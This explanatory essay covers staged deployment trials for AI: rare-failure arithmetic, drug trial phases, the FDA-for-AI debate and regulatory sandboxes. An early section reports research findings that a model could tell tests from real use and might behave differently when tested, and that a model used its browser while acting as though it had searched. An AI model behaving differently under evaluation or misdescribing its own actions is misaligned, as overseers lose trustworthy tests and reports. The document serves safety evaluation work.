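# Staged deployment trials for AI: what they find, what they miss and who consents

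## What a staged deployment trial is and how much it can detect

In a staged deployment trial, an organisation puts an AI system to real use on a limited scale, monitors it, and decides whether to widen that use, change the system or stop. A hospital might let an AI system draft notes for ten doctors before offering it to a thousand. A taxi company might send twenty driverless cars into one district before it covers a city. The approach draws on public pilot programmes, regulators' supervised test schemes and the phases of drug testing. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) applies those phases to hospital AI.

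The case for staged deployment rests on what the technology scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma. Nobody knows a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) argues that better forecasting will never remove the surprises, and that society should treat the introduction of a new technology as an experiment, to be monitored closely and enlarged step by step. A small stage protects people by exposing few of them, but that also means it can detect little.

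### Neighbouring practices

Laboratory testing gives a system tasks that nobody depends on. It is cheap, and testers can include situations too dangerous to try on the public. But test tasks differ from real ones, and some AI systems can detect the difference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. A model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

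In a more realistic test, the same researchers replayed real past conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply, which no user saw. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was much too low. It concerned a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and real use produced 35.2. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the replay and live environments.

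In shadow mode, a system runs on live cases while its operators record the outputs and nobody acts on them. The chest X-ray system in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) started this way, with its outputs hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. Shadow mode shows how a system performs on the hospital's actual patients and data. It cannot show how people use the output, so it cannot detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It also cannot directly establish that a system saves specialists any work, as *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out. A staged deployment trial begins when somebody first acts on the system's output.

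A pilot is a small, temporary version of a service that an organisation runs to decide whether to adopt it widely. Some pilots are staged deployment trials. Others measure only cost or popularity, with no stopping criterion set in advance. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a product, often with some rules relaxed. The testing may or may not involve real users. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn against treating participation in a sandbox as proof of safety, because approvals and reports are evidence of a process and someone still has to do the technical tests.

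Ordinary software companies also release gradually. They send a small share of traffic to the new version while the old one keeps running, or they open a feature to a growing fraction of users and run statistical tests along the way. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reviews both practices. A staged deployment trial works in much the same way, and the difference is one of degree. A release becomes a trial when its operators look for harm to people as well as faults in the software, and use what they find to decide the next step. Once a product is in general use, the continuing collection of evidence of harm is called post-market surveillance.

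### The parts of a trial

Every staged deployment trial must limit who the system can affect and record its exposure, which is the number of people, cases, miles or hours over which a failure could have appeared. The right unit depends on the failure. A thousand consultations with one doctor give a thousand chances to see a wrong dose, but only one chance to see how a doctor comes to rely on the system.

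Someone must then measure the results and compare them with a stage gate, the condition the system must meet before its operators widen its use or reduce supervision. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design for AI-assisted reports on medical scans, has phases running from a prototype with no clinical exposure, through shadow mode, to routine use. To enter each new phase, the system must meet criteria that the hospital set in advance, which cover how staff use the system as well as its accuracy. Setting them in advance matters because people who have spent years on a system can find a reason to continue after almost any result.

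A staged trial must also include a way to stop the deployment. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats this as part of what makes introducing a technology an experiment. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found much discussion of procedures for retiring medical AI but little direct evidence of how organisations do it, so it is less clear whether stopping works in practice.

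Stopping a trial does not reverse its effects. Switching off a system that wrongly refuses benefit claims prevents new refusals, but it does not help families who have already gone without money. One of van de Poel's sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment is that harm be reversible or, where it cannot be, that victims receive compensation. Another is that organisers avoid locking society into the technology while the experiment is running.

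### Failures, sorted by what it takes to see them

A failure mode is a distinct way that a system, or people's use of it, can go wrong. Some failure modes are frequent and obvious. If a telephone booking assistant cuts off one caller in ten, thirty calls will almost certainly reveal the fault.

Other errors are just as frequent, but nobody measures them. Omissions in AI-drafted medical notes may be especially hard to catch because the doctor has to notice what is missing, according to *For the record* (2026), a review of voice tools for clinical records. A trial that counts only the corrections doctors make will miss many omissions, and enrolling ten times as many patients will not help. The trial needs a different measurement, such as comparing the notes with recordings of the visits.

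A six-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many people take part. As an extreme case, Van de Poel notes that more than fifty years of running nuclear power stations have taught us very little about storing their waste safely for up to 10,000 years. Other failures appear only when many people use a system at once. For example, a route planner that helps one driver can send all of a city's drivers down the same side street.

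A small stage without attacks is also poor evidence that a system can withstand them. A system with two hundred users may not be worth attacking, and an attacker who has found a weakness may wait until there is more to steal. Organisers do better to hire people to attack the system.

The remaining failures are merely rare. For these, the number of cases matters most, and we can calculate how much a trial of a given size is likely to reveal.

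### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the probability that a failure strikes any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent. One case escapes the failure with probability 1 − p, and n cases all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 case in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1% after 100 cases, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Trials of 10,000 cases produce one such failure on average, but some produce two or three, and 37% produce none. A 95% chance of seeing the failure requires about 30,000 cases.

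Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives the rule of three. If a trial of n independent cases ends with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) of about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) brought the rule to surgeons' attention, crediting a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician J. Hanley. Keyhole surgery was growing fast, and surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk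 of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

Those limits are the worst rates that fit the data reasonably well and should not be read as estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons between treatments can become incoherent. The assumption behind the formula calls for equal caution. If a voice system always misunderstands one regional accent and no speaker with that accent takes part, the trial cannot detect that failure, however large n is.

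The rule of three also applies only to a single kind of failure that somebody has thought to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) examine how likely the next case is to bring a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. They used about 5,000 records of programmers working with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

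Their method lets testers check the results after every session and stop when they are satisfied, which is how people tend to run trials in practice. Limits calculated for a fixed number of cases generally lose their guarantee when used this way. But the researchers acknowledge that no amount of sampling can set an upper limit on expected harm when an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

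### When observers miss the failure

So far the arithmetic has assumed that any failure that happens gets noticed. Let s be the chance that an observer recognises a failure when it occurs. Each case then yields a recognised failure with probability p × s, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − ps)^n. For the failure that strikes 1 case in 10,000:

| Cases in the trial | Observers recognise every failure | Observers recognise half | Observers recognise one in ten |
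|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Poor recognition has the same effect as a smaller trial. If observers recognise only one failure in ten, a trial of 10,000 cases can detect only as much as a trial of 1,000 in which they recognise every failure. The rule of three becomes 3/(ns), where n is the number of cases and s is the share of failures that observers recognise. More people also come to harm before anyone notices. On average, the failure harms 1/s people up to and including the first recognised case, which means one person if observers recognise every failure and ten if they recognise a tenth. If the organisers wait for three reports before they believe there is a pattern, the average rises from ten to thirty.

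Vets have long worked with this problem. In a worked example on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers 4,092 tests for a disease that infects 0.65 animals in 1,000. The chance of finding no cases is 7% if surveillance detects every infected animal it tests, and 26% if it detects half. The timing of tests can matter as much as their accuracy. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* calculates that a scheme that aims to find a disease within seven days but tests every four weeks loses three quarters of its chance of doing so, even with a perfect test.

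In practice, s can be very low for side effects of medicines. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that British health workers formally reported 10% or less of them, and a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis reached the national monitoring programme. This disease strips the skin from the body, so doctors can hardly have overlooked it, and the missing cases were presumably seen but not reported. These figures come from voluntary reporting. A trial that follows up every participant should do much better, but organisers who assume that s is close to 1 ought to explain why.

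Existing AI tests show that imperfect observers can make rare misbehaviour harder to detect or increase the number of sessions needed. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 samples, for which the rule of three alone would give a limit of roughly 0.0004%. They assumed that their auditors would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown types. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could hope to detect to about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher. Li and colleagues used a cheap, fallible automatic labeller and checked only some of its verdicts against reference labels, which they treated as correct. On average, this reduced the number of reference labels they needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. In a live trial, each extra session would involve a real user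 rather than just more computing time.

### Consent and external validity

Informed consent means agreeing voluntarily to take part after the organisers have explained the purpose, the risks and the right to withdraw. A patient gives it if she agrees to let an AI system draft her doctor's notes after being told that the drafts may contain errors and that she can refuse and still see the doctor. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car has not been told about the risks or asked to agree to them. Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can work for most new technologies, because organisers often cannot identify everyone at risk, any one person could veto a benefit to all, and the necessary information may not exist yet. He proposes that organisers inform people, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, give participants a say in the experiment and let them leave.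 Because a majority can vote to put the risk on a minority, he also calls for protection for vulnerable people and a fair division of hazards and benefits. Organisers can tell participants only what they know themselves, and after 300 cases without harm, the rule of three lets them say only that the risk is probably below 1 in 100.

External validity is the degree to which a trial's result holds for other people, places, times and scales. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* gives the example of an AI system that works well in one hospital but may fail in the next because the patients differ or the doctors use their computers differently. More cases from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, since the limit of 3/n covers only cases like those already in the trial. People who volunteer to test a product early may also bring it different tasks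 from the general public. Li and colleagues' method can correct for this difference, but only when the organisers know how the two groups' mixtures of tasks compare, which they seldom do in a small first stage.

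## Drug trials: what each phase finds and what appears only after approval

Before a new medicine reaches the public, it goes through a series of trials, most of them larger than the one before. Researchers have counted how often these trials missed something, so drug testing offers unusually good evidence about what staged trials can do. Many people also want regulators to copy this system for AI.

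### The four phases

Before anyone in the United States takes an experimental drug, its developer must send animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The agency then has 30 days to review them. According to FDA's *Step 3*, officials can delay or stop a trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or give them misleading information, though they rarely do.

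The figures below come from that guide and from the federal rule that defines the first three phases, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*.

| Phase | People | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises | About 70% |
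| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether the drug seems to work for one disease, and its common short-term side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | How safe the drug is in ordinary use | |

Multiplying the percentages shows that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 make it through the trials. Phase 1 must give researchers enough information about doses and effects to design a sound phase 2. Phase 3 starts once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works, and its results go into the application to the regulator for approval.

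The FDA long expected two large controlled trials before approval. In February 2026, two of its senior officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. The law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* includes the objection that a single trial may not reveal all the risks of a drug that very large numbers of people will take for a common condition such as diabetes.

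Even a large trial can't rule out rare harms. If half of the 3,000 people in a phase 3 trial receive the drug and none of those 1,500 has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, by the rule of three. If 80 people took the drug in a phase 1 trial and none had liver failure, the limit would be about 1 in 27.

### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so they cannot tell whether more patients are dying in one group. A data monitoring committee, a panel of experts with access to the unblinded results, checks for this. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the trial's sponsor appoints the members, who should be independent of it, and they recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA strongly recommends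 a committee where participants risk death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency research in which doctors cannot obtain everyone's consent.

The committee's main advantage is that it can compare the groups. Some reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, are so distinctive that a single case points to the drug. But a heart attack in a 70-year-old might have happened anyway, so the committee can link heart attacks to the drug only if they are more common in the group taking it.

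Looking at a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the treatment has no effect. If they apply that standard at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. So before the trial begins, they set stricter thresholds for the early looks.

*Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a plan for a trial on preventing premature birth, uses a common stopping rule called an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Stopping at the halfway point requires a difference between groups so large that chance alone would produce it with a probability of no more than 0.0031. The threshold at the end is 0.0497, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The surgical trial in *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following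 emergency abdominal surgery* has a stricter rule. Its committee can advise stopping only if the difference in deaths passes a threshold of 0.001 at two successive analyses, the first after results from 200 patients or 75 deaths.

A threshold that guards against false alarms also keeps patients on a treatment for longer when it really is harmful. The committee usually doesn't make the final decision; in the premature birth trial, a steering group does. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, recommends that researchers specify in advance who will see the interim results and who can end the trial.

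### TGN1412: six men and no time to stop

A committee that meets every few months cannot protect trial participants from harm that comes within hours. On 13 March 2006, staff at a London hospital gave six healthy young men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. They started the infusions about ten minutes apart. All six men developed a cytokine storm, a life-threatening surge of inflammatory proteins, and some were permanently injured, as *Living in LALA land?* recounts.

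In one sense phase 1 worked, because only six people had taken the drug when the trial exposed a danger that animal tests had missed. According to the review *TGN1412*, monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which hinted at the danger, and the developers had done too few laboratory tests on human cells. Based on the animal results, they had set the starting dose at a fraction of the level they expected to be harmless, but the human immune system was far more sensitive than the animals'.

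But the trial injured more people than it needed to. The drug harmed everyone who received it, so one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger. If a reaction takes an hour to appear and staff start a new infusion every ten minutes, six people have received the drug before the first one reacts. Staff could have spared the other five if they had waited a day after the first man's infusion. Similarly, a company that sends a software update to 1% of its users limits how many people are at risk, but if they all receive it in the same minute, the company cannot use what happens to the first to protect the rest.

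### Rofecoxib: a warning that experts explained away

Rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. In the VIGOR trial, Merck compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the digestive tract. However, about 20 patients on rofecoxib (0.5%) had heart attacks, compared with about four on naproxen (0.1%).

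The investigators speculated that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. With no placebo group, the trial could not show whether they were right. The FDA had the results in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about them until April 2002, according to the timeline in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people who had already had bowel polyps, to test whether the drug could prevent more. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 people on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other events involving blood clots, compared with 26 on the placebo. The extra risk became apparent after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

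The first strong sign of harm came about a year after approval, more than four years before the withdrawal. Part of that delay came from the choice of comparison drug and from the experts' willingness to believe the more comfortable explanation. The early sign counts against the common account, which APPROVe supports, that this was a slow harm only a long trial could detect.

Trial size also mattered. At VIGOR's rates, a trial with 500 people on each drug would have produced two or three heart attacks in one group and one or none in the other, too few to draw a conclusion from. Routine reports from doctors were unlikely to reveal the risk, because few doctors would blame a painkiller for a heart attack.

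*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* estimates that more than 80 million people took the drug and suggests that it may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The 1.3 million figure assumes that every user had the excess risk found in APPROVe, 16 events per 1,000 patients. It is probably much too high, since many people take painkillers for days or weeks rather than years. At a tenth of that excess risk, the drug would still have caused 128,000 additional events.

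### How often approval comes before the warning

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined how often safety problems emerge after approval, as they did with rofecoxib. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and safety communications from the agency. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

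Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases regulators had learned something that changed how doctors should use a drug, rather than concluding that approving it was a mistake. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs that received accelerated approval, which relies on early or indirect signs of benefit, and almost twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. These are associations, and drugs for very serious illnesses may be riskier anyway, but the findings fit the idea that hasty approval leaves more to discover later. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) adds that most of the trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

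These counts measure regulators' actions, which are an imperfect guide to how many people were harmed. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found a similar overall share in Europe, 53 of 185 new medicines. But the French regulator had issued communications about 50 of them and the Spanish regulator about only 21, so a count based on Spain alone would have made new drugs look much safer.

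A drug can stay on the market for years after the first report that it causes harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined medicines that were withdrawn in at least one country. Among those introduced after 1960, the first report of a harmful reaction came a median of four years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of ten years after launch.

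### Who agrees, and whom the results describe

The main international standard for consent is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. An independent ethics committee must approve a study before it begins, and can suspend it later. Researchers must explain in plain language the study's purpose and risks, who is paying for it, and what will happen if a participant is harmed. They may not punish anyone who refuses or withdraws.

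Consent could not have protected the TGN1412 volunteers, because nobody had foreseen the reaction and withdrawing from the trial would have done little once the antibody was in their blood. After approval, patients who start a new drug agree to a treatment, not an experiment, although on Downing and colleagues' figures the drug has a nearly one in three chance of receiving a significant new warning from regulators within ten years.

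Researchers also often exclude people who are frail or who take other medicines. This protects those people during the trial, but doctors then have little trial evidence on how the drug affects them. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* reports on a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease, whose participants were healthier and better educated than most people their age. The trial's investigators argue that such selection limits the result's relevance to other people only if the drug acts differently in them.

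That is true of relative risk, but patients care about the absolute number. A drug that doubles the risk of a heart attack adds one case per 1,000 people whose normal risk is 1 in 1,000, and 20 cases per 1,000 people whose normal risk is 20 in 1,000. The healthy group will also have too few heart attacks to reveal the doubling. Under the 2024 Declaration, researchers should weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them.

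### Should AI need approval like a drug?

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Carpenter and Ezell (2024) had already examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?*, which defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse approval and is harder to satisfy than a company's own managers, companies test more than they otherwise would. They also have reason to behave well, because they will soon seek approval for another product.

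Supporters also value the evidence that such a system produces. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the public lacks clear proof of what AI systems are good for, and that regulators cannot weigh harms against benefits without it. Unlike drug companies, AI companies can release a product without first showing that it works, leaving customers to find out.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for drug-style approval exist yet in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). A drug is a fixed molecule, so the results from a thousand patients are all evidence about the same thing. An AI company may change its model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain the model or connect it to new tools. If a developer replaces a system after 10,000 cases without a failure, the rule of three's bound on the failure rate applies to the old version but may not apply to the new one.

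A drug trial also tests a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, whereas people use a general AI system to write software, to ask about chest pain and for many purposes its makers never considered. Toxicologists know to check the liver and have standard ways to measure damage to it, but Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable list of indicators for catastrophic risks from AI. Hiring people to attack a model helps, though they tend to try only the attacks they can imagine. The stress tests that regulators ran on lenders before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar limit, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

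The third difference is that an AI system can harm people who have never used it. A pill mostly affects the person who swallows it, although antibiotics also breed resistant bacteria. If an AI system helps someone commit fraud, the victim may be a non-user. A trial that compares users with non-users would miss that harm, or would even record it as a worse outcome for the non-users. Nobody asks the victim for consent either. A model that fails its trial could also still do harm if thieves copied it and ran it, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf.

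Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials remove dangerous medicines from sale but not block them beforehand. Federal law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could learn in the same way, from reporting rules and better tests. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might occur before regulators have learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to consider approval seriously, but it too lists reforms they should pursue before applying approval to frontier models.

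More recent critics object to the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Three drug phases in sequence would take longer than that even at their quickest, so a model could be obsolete before it was approved. This is a strong argument against copying the drug timetable, but a weaker one against requiring approval before release, because a regulator could require shorter tests and reuse evidence from earlier versions that are similar enough. Deciding which versions qualify would be difficult.

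Others distrust whoever would hold the veto. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes, which is a particular danger when their products generate speech. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditors to a regulator under White House control. That would address the political risk, but an auditor that can't block a release gives companies less reason to run tests they might fail.

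The analogy works best where the AI system has a narrow job. A system that looks for tumours on scans, for example, has a defined use and patients whom researchers can follow. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Generative AI fits the analogy less well. Digital Health Insights reports that in 2026 the agency asked for public comments on what to do when developers cannot specify changes in advance, and on whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

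AI companies could in principle monitor their products better than drug companies, because they can record every reply. They can also withdraw a faulty version from their own servers within minutes. But a regulator that approves a product on the promise of later evidence has to make sure that the company provides it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

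## Regulatory sandboxes: from British finance to the EU AI Act

Drug regulators act mainly as gatekeepers, but a regulator that runs a sandbox also advises the companies it supervises. Supporters promise that sandboxes will help companies obey the law and reveal how their products fail. A few meetings with officials can teach a company what the law requires, but finding failures takes real use, enough cases and someone to check the results. Most of the evidence about sandboxes concerns the help companies get.

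### How the British sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened its sandbox to applicants in 2016. A firm had to show that its product was new, would benefit consumers, fell within the FCA's field and was ready to test, and that it needed the sandbox to test it. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first two rounds.

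A firm without a licence received a restricted one that covered only the test. The FCA's default standards suggested a test of three to six months, with enough customers to produce meaningful statistics. Firms were to tell customers about the test, and customers kept their right to complain to the financial ombudsman. The FCA added safeguards to suit each product. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to refund any money that went missing, and human advisers checked the recommendations of automated advice services. Every firm also needed an exit plan for closing the test at any point with minimal harm to customers.

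Using human advisers was sensible because an expert can recognise bad pension advice on the day the software produces it. The customer may not find out for thirty years, so a six-month test that relied on complaints would miss the problem.

Other countries soon copied the idea. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen cites an official count of about 100 sandboxes around the world by 2023. Regulators have used them in fields as varied as driverless cars and legal services. Medical sandboxes now include Britain's AI Airlock for medical products and Utah's scheme for AI that prescribes drugs.

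### What researchers have measured

In 2017 the FCA assessed its own sandbox favourably. It reported that firms were getting products to market faster, raising money more easily and testing more ideas. It also said that it had worked with firms to build in suitable protection for consumers. Allen observes that the first three benefits go mainly to the firms. The fourth finding shows that safeguards existed, but not whether they protected consumers.

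The best-known independent study is by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They found that after entering the British sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital and became 50% more likely to raise any. Entrants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The economists favoured the explanation that the sandbox had reduced investors' uncertainty about the firms and the rules they would face. But they could not rule out that investors were treating admission as an endorsement, in which case firms would have raised the extra money whatever the tests found. They also cautioned that sandboxes have aims besides raising capital, such as consumer welfare and financial stability.

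The FCA (2026) reported that about 71% of the firms that had taken part in its sandbox were still active in September 2026. It is still studying whether they kept offering the products they had tested. Survival is a poor guide to what a test found, since a firm may drop a dangerous product and prosper with another. A firm may also close because the test showed that its only product harms people. In that case the test succeeded, but the firm counts among the 29% that are no longer active.

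AI now features in 37% of applications to the FCA's innovation services, up from 31% in 2025, and the FCA has added two programmes for it. The Supercharged Sandbox, launched with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing lets firms with more finished systems try them in real markets with advice from FCA staff. Live Testing is therefore much closer to a staged deployment trial than the Supercharged Sandbox is, and more likely to show how customers and employees use a system. But the FCA's November 2026 review of its innovation services lists no failures from either programme or from the main sandbox, so banks can't learn from it what to check for in their own systems.

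### How much can regulators learn?

Allen argues that regulators learn less from sandboxes than supporters suppose, because firms choose whether to apply. A firm that designed its product to comply with existing law doesn't need a sandbox, and a firm that believes the law doesn't cover it will stay away. This makes sandbox results a bad basis for estimating how often products fail across the market. Self-selection matters less for discovering that a failure is possible. If an automated adviser in a sandbox recommends risky shares to a customer who is about to retire, regulators learn that automated advice can fail in this way, even though the firm chose to apply.

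She also worries about the regulators' judgement. Officials who have chosen a firm and spent months helping it will want it to succeed, and much of what they know about the product comes from the firm. They may adopt the firm's view of the risks and so overlook failures, and they may hesitate to share bad news with other regulators.

The law professor Douglas Sarro studied Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to Allen, Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. On Sarro's account, these sandboxes were bad at catching unfamiliar risks before they did serious harm, which is the point of starting small. Other sandboxes may do better, since crypto is unusually volatile.

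Sandboxes are also expensive. In a 2019 report for the United Nations Secretary-General's adviser on financial inclusion, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The report also found that regulators did not need live testing to settle most of the legal questions that came up. Allen takes this as a sign that an advice office could provide much of the benefit without relaxing any rules. She is probably right if the aim is to help firms comply, but an advice office cannot find out what happens when customers use the product. The case for paying for live tests therefore rests on the failures they reveal, and regulators have published little about those.

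Defenders reply that helping firms comply also protects the public. The data policy think tank CIPL (2025) describes a well-designed sandbox as "collaborative compliance", in which the regulator and the firm work out together how the law applies to a new product. A start-up that understands the rules is less likely to break them by accident, and about 70% of applications to the FCA's sandbox come from firms no more than two years old. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, adds that regulators can adjust a sandbox quickly. By contrast, the EU took three years to pass its AI law, which it first proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

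Whether a sandbox makes the public safer depends on what firms could do without it. A firm cannot sell investment advice in Britain without the FCA's permission, so a sandbox may expose customers to firms that could not otherwise have reached them yet. But an AI company can usually release a chatbot without permission. If a sandbox leads it to start with 500 supervised users instead of five million unsupervised ones, the public is safer even if the supervision is imperfect.

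Allen also doubts that generative AI has much to offer, citing failures from 2024 such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". AI has improved since then, so that part of her argument no longer holds, but her points about what regulators learn do not depend on it.

### Supervised sandboxes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, obliges governments to provide sandboxes but leaves companies free to ignore them. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 57*, each member state must set up at least one or join another country's. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* also allows companies to test some systems on real people outside a sandbox. The two routes have different rules:

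| | Supervised sandbox | Test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Innovative AI systems not yet on the market | High-risk AI systems not yet on the market |
| How it starts | The company and the authority agree a plan | The authority approves the company's plan, and in many cases silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Time limit for tests on real people | Six months plus six, unless the authority waives it | Six months, plus six if the company gives notice and explains why |
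| Consent for tests on real people | Required, with an exception for law enforcement | Required, with the same exception |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance | No special protection |

"High-risk" is the Act's term for uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and for AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices.

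The protection from fines gives companies a reason to be candid. In a sandbox, a company that discovers its hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants can ask the regulator for help in fixing the fault, whereas telling the regulator outside one could lead to a fine. The company must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can suspend the test if there is no effective way to control a serious risk. But The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) points out that in fields such as healthcare and employment, individuals bear the harm from a failed test. An applicant who never learns that the software was at fault is unlikely to claim compensation.

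Other employers may not hear about the age bias either. When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report, which the public can read only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover good practice, incidents and lessons. An authority could use its annual report to warn employers about the bias without naming the company.

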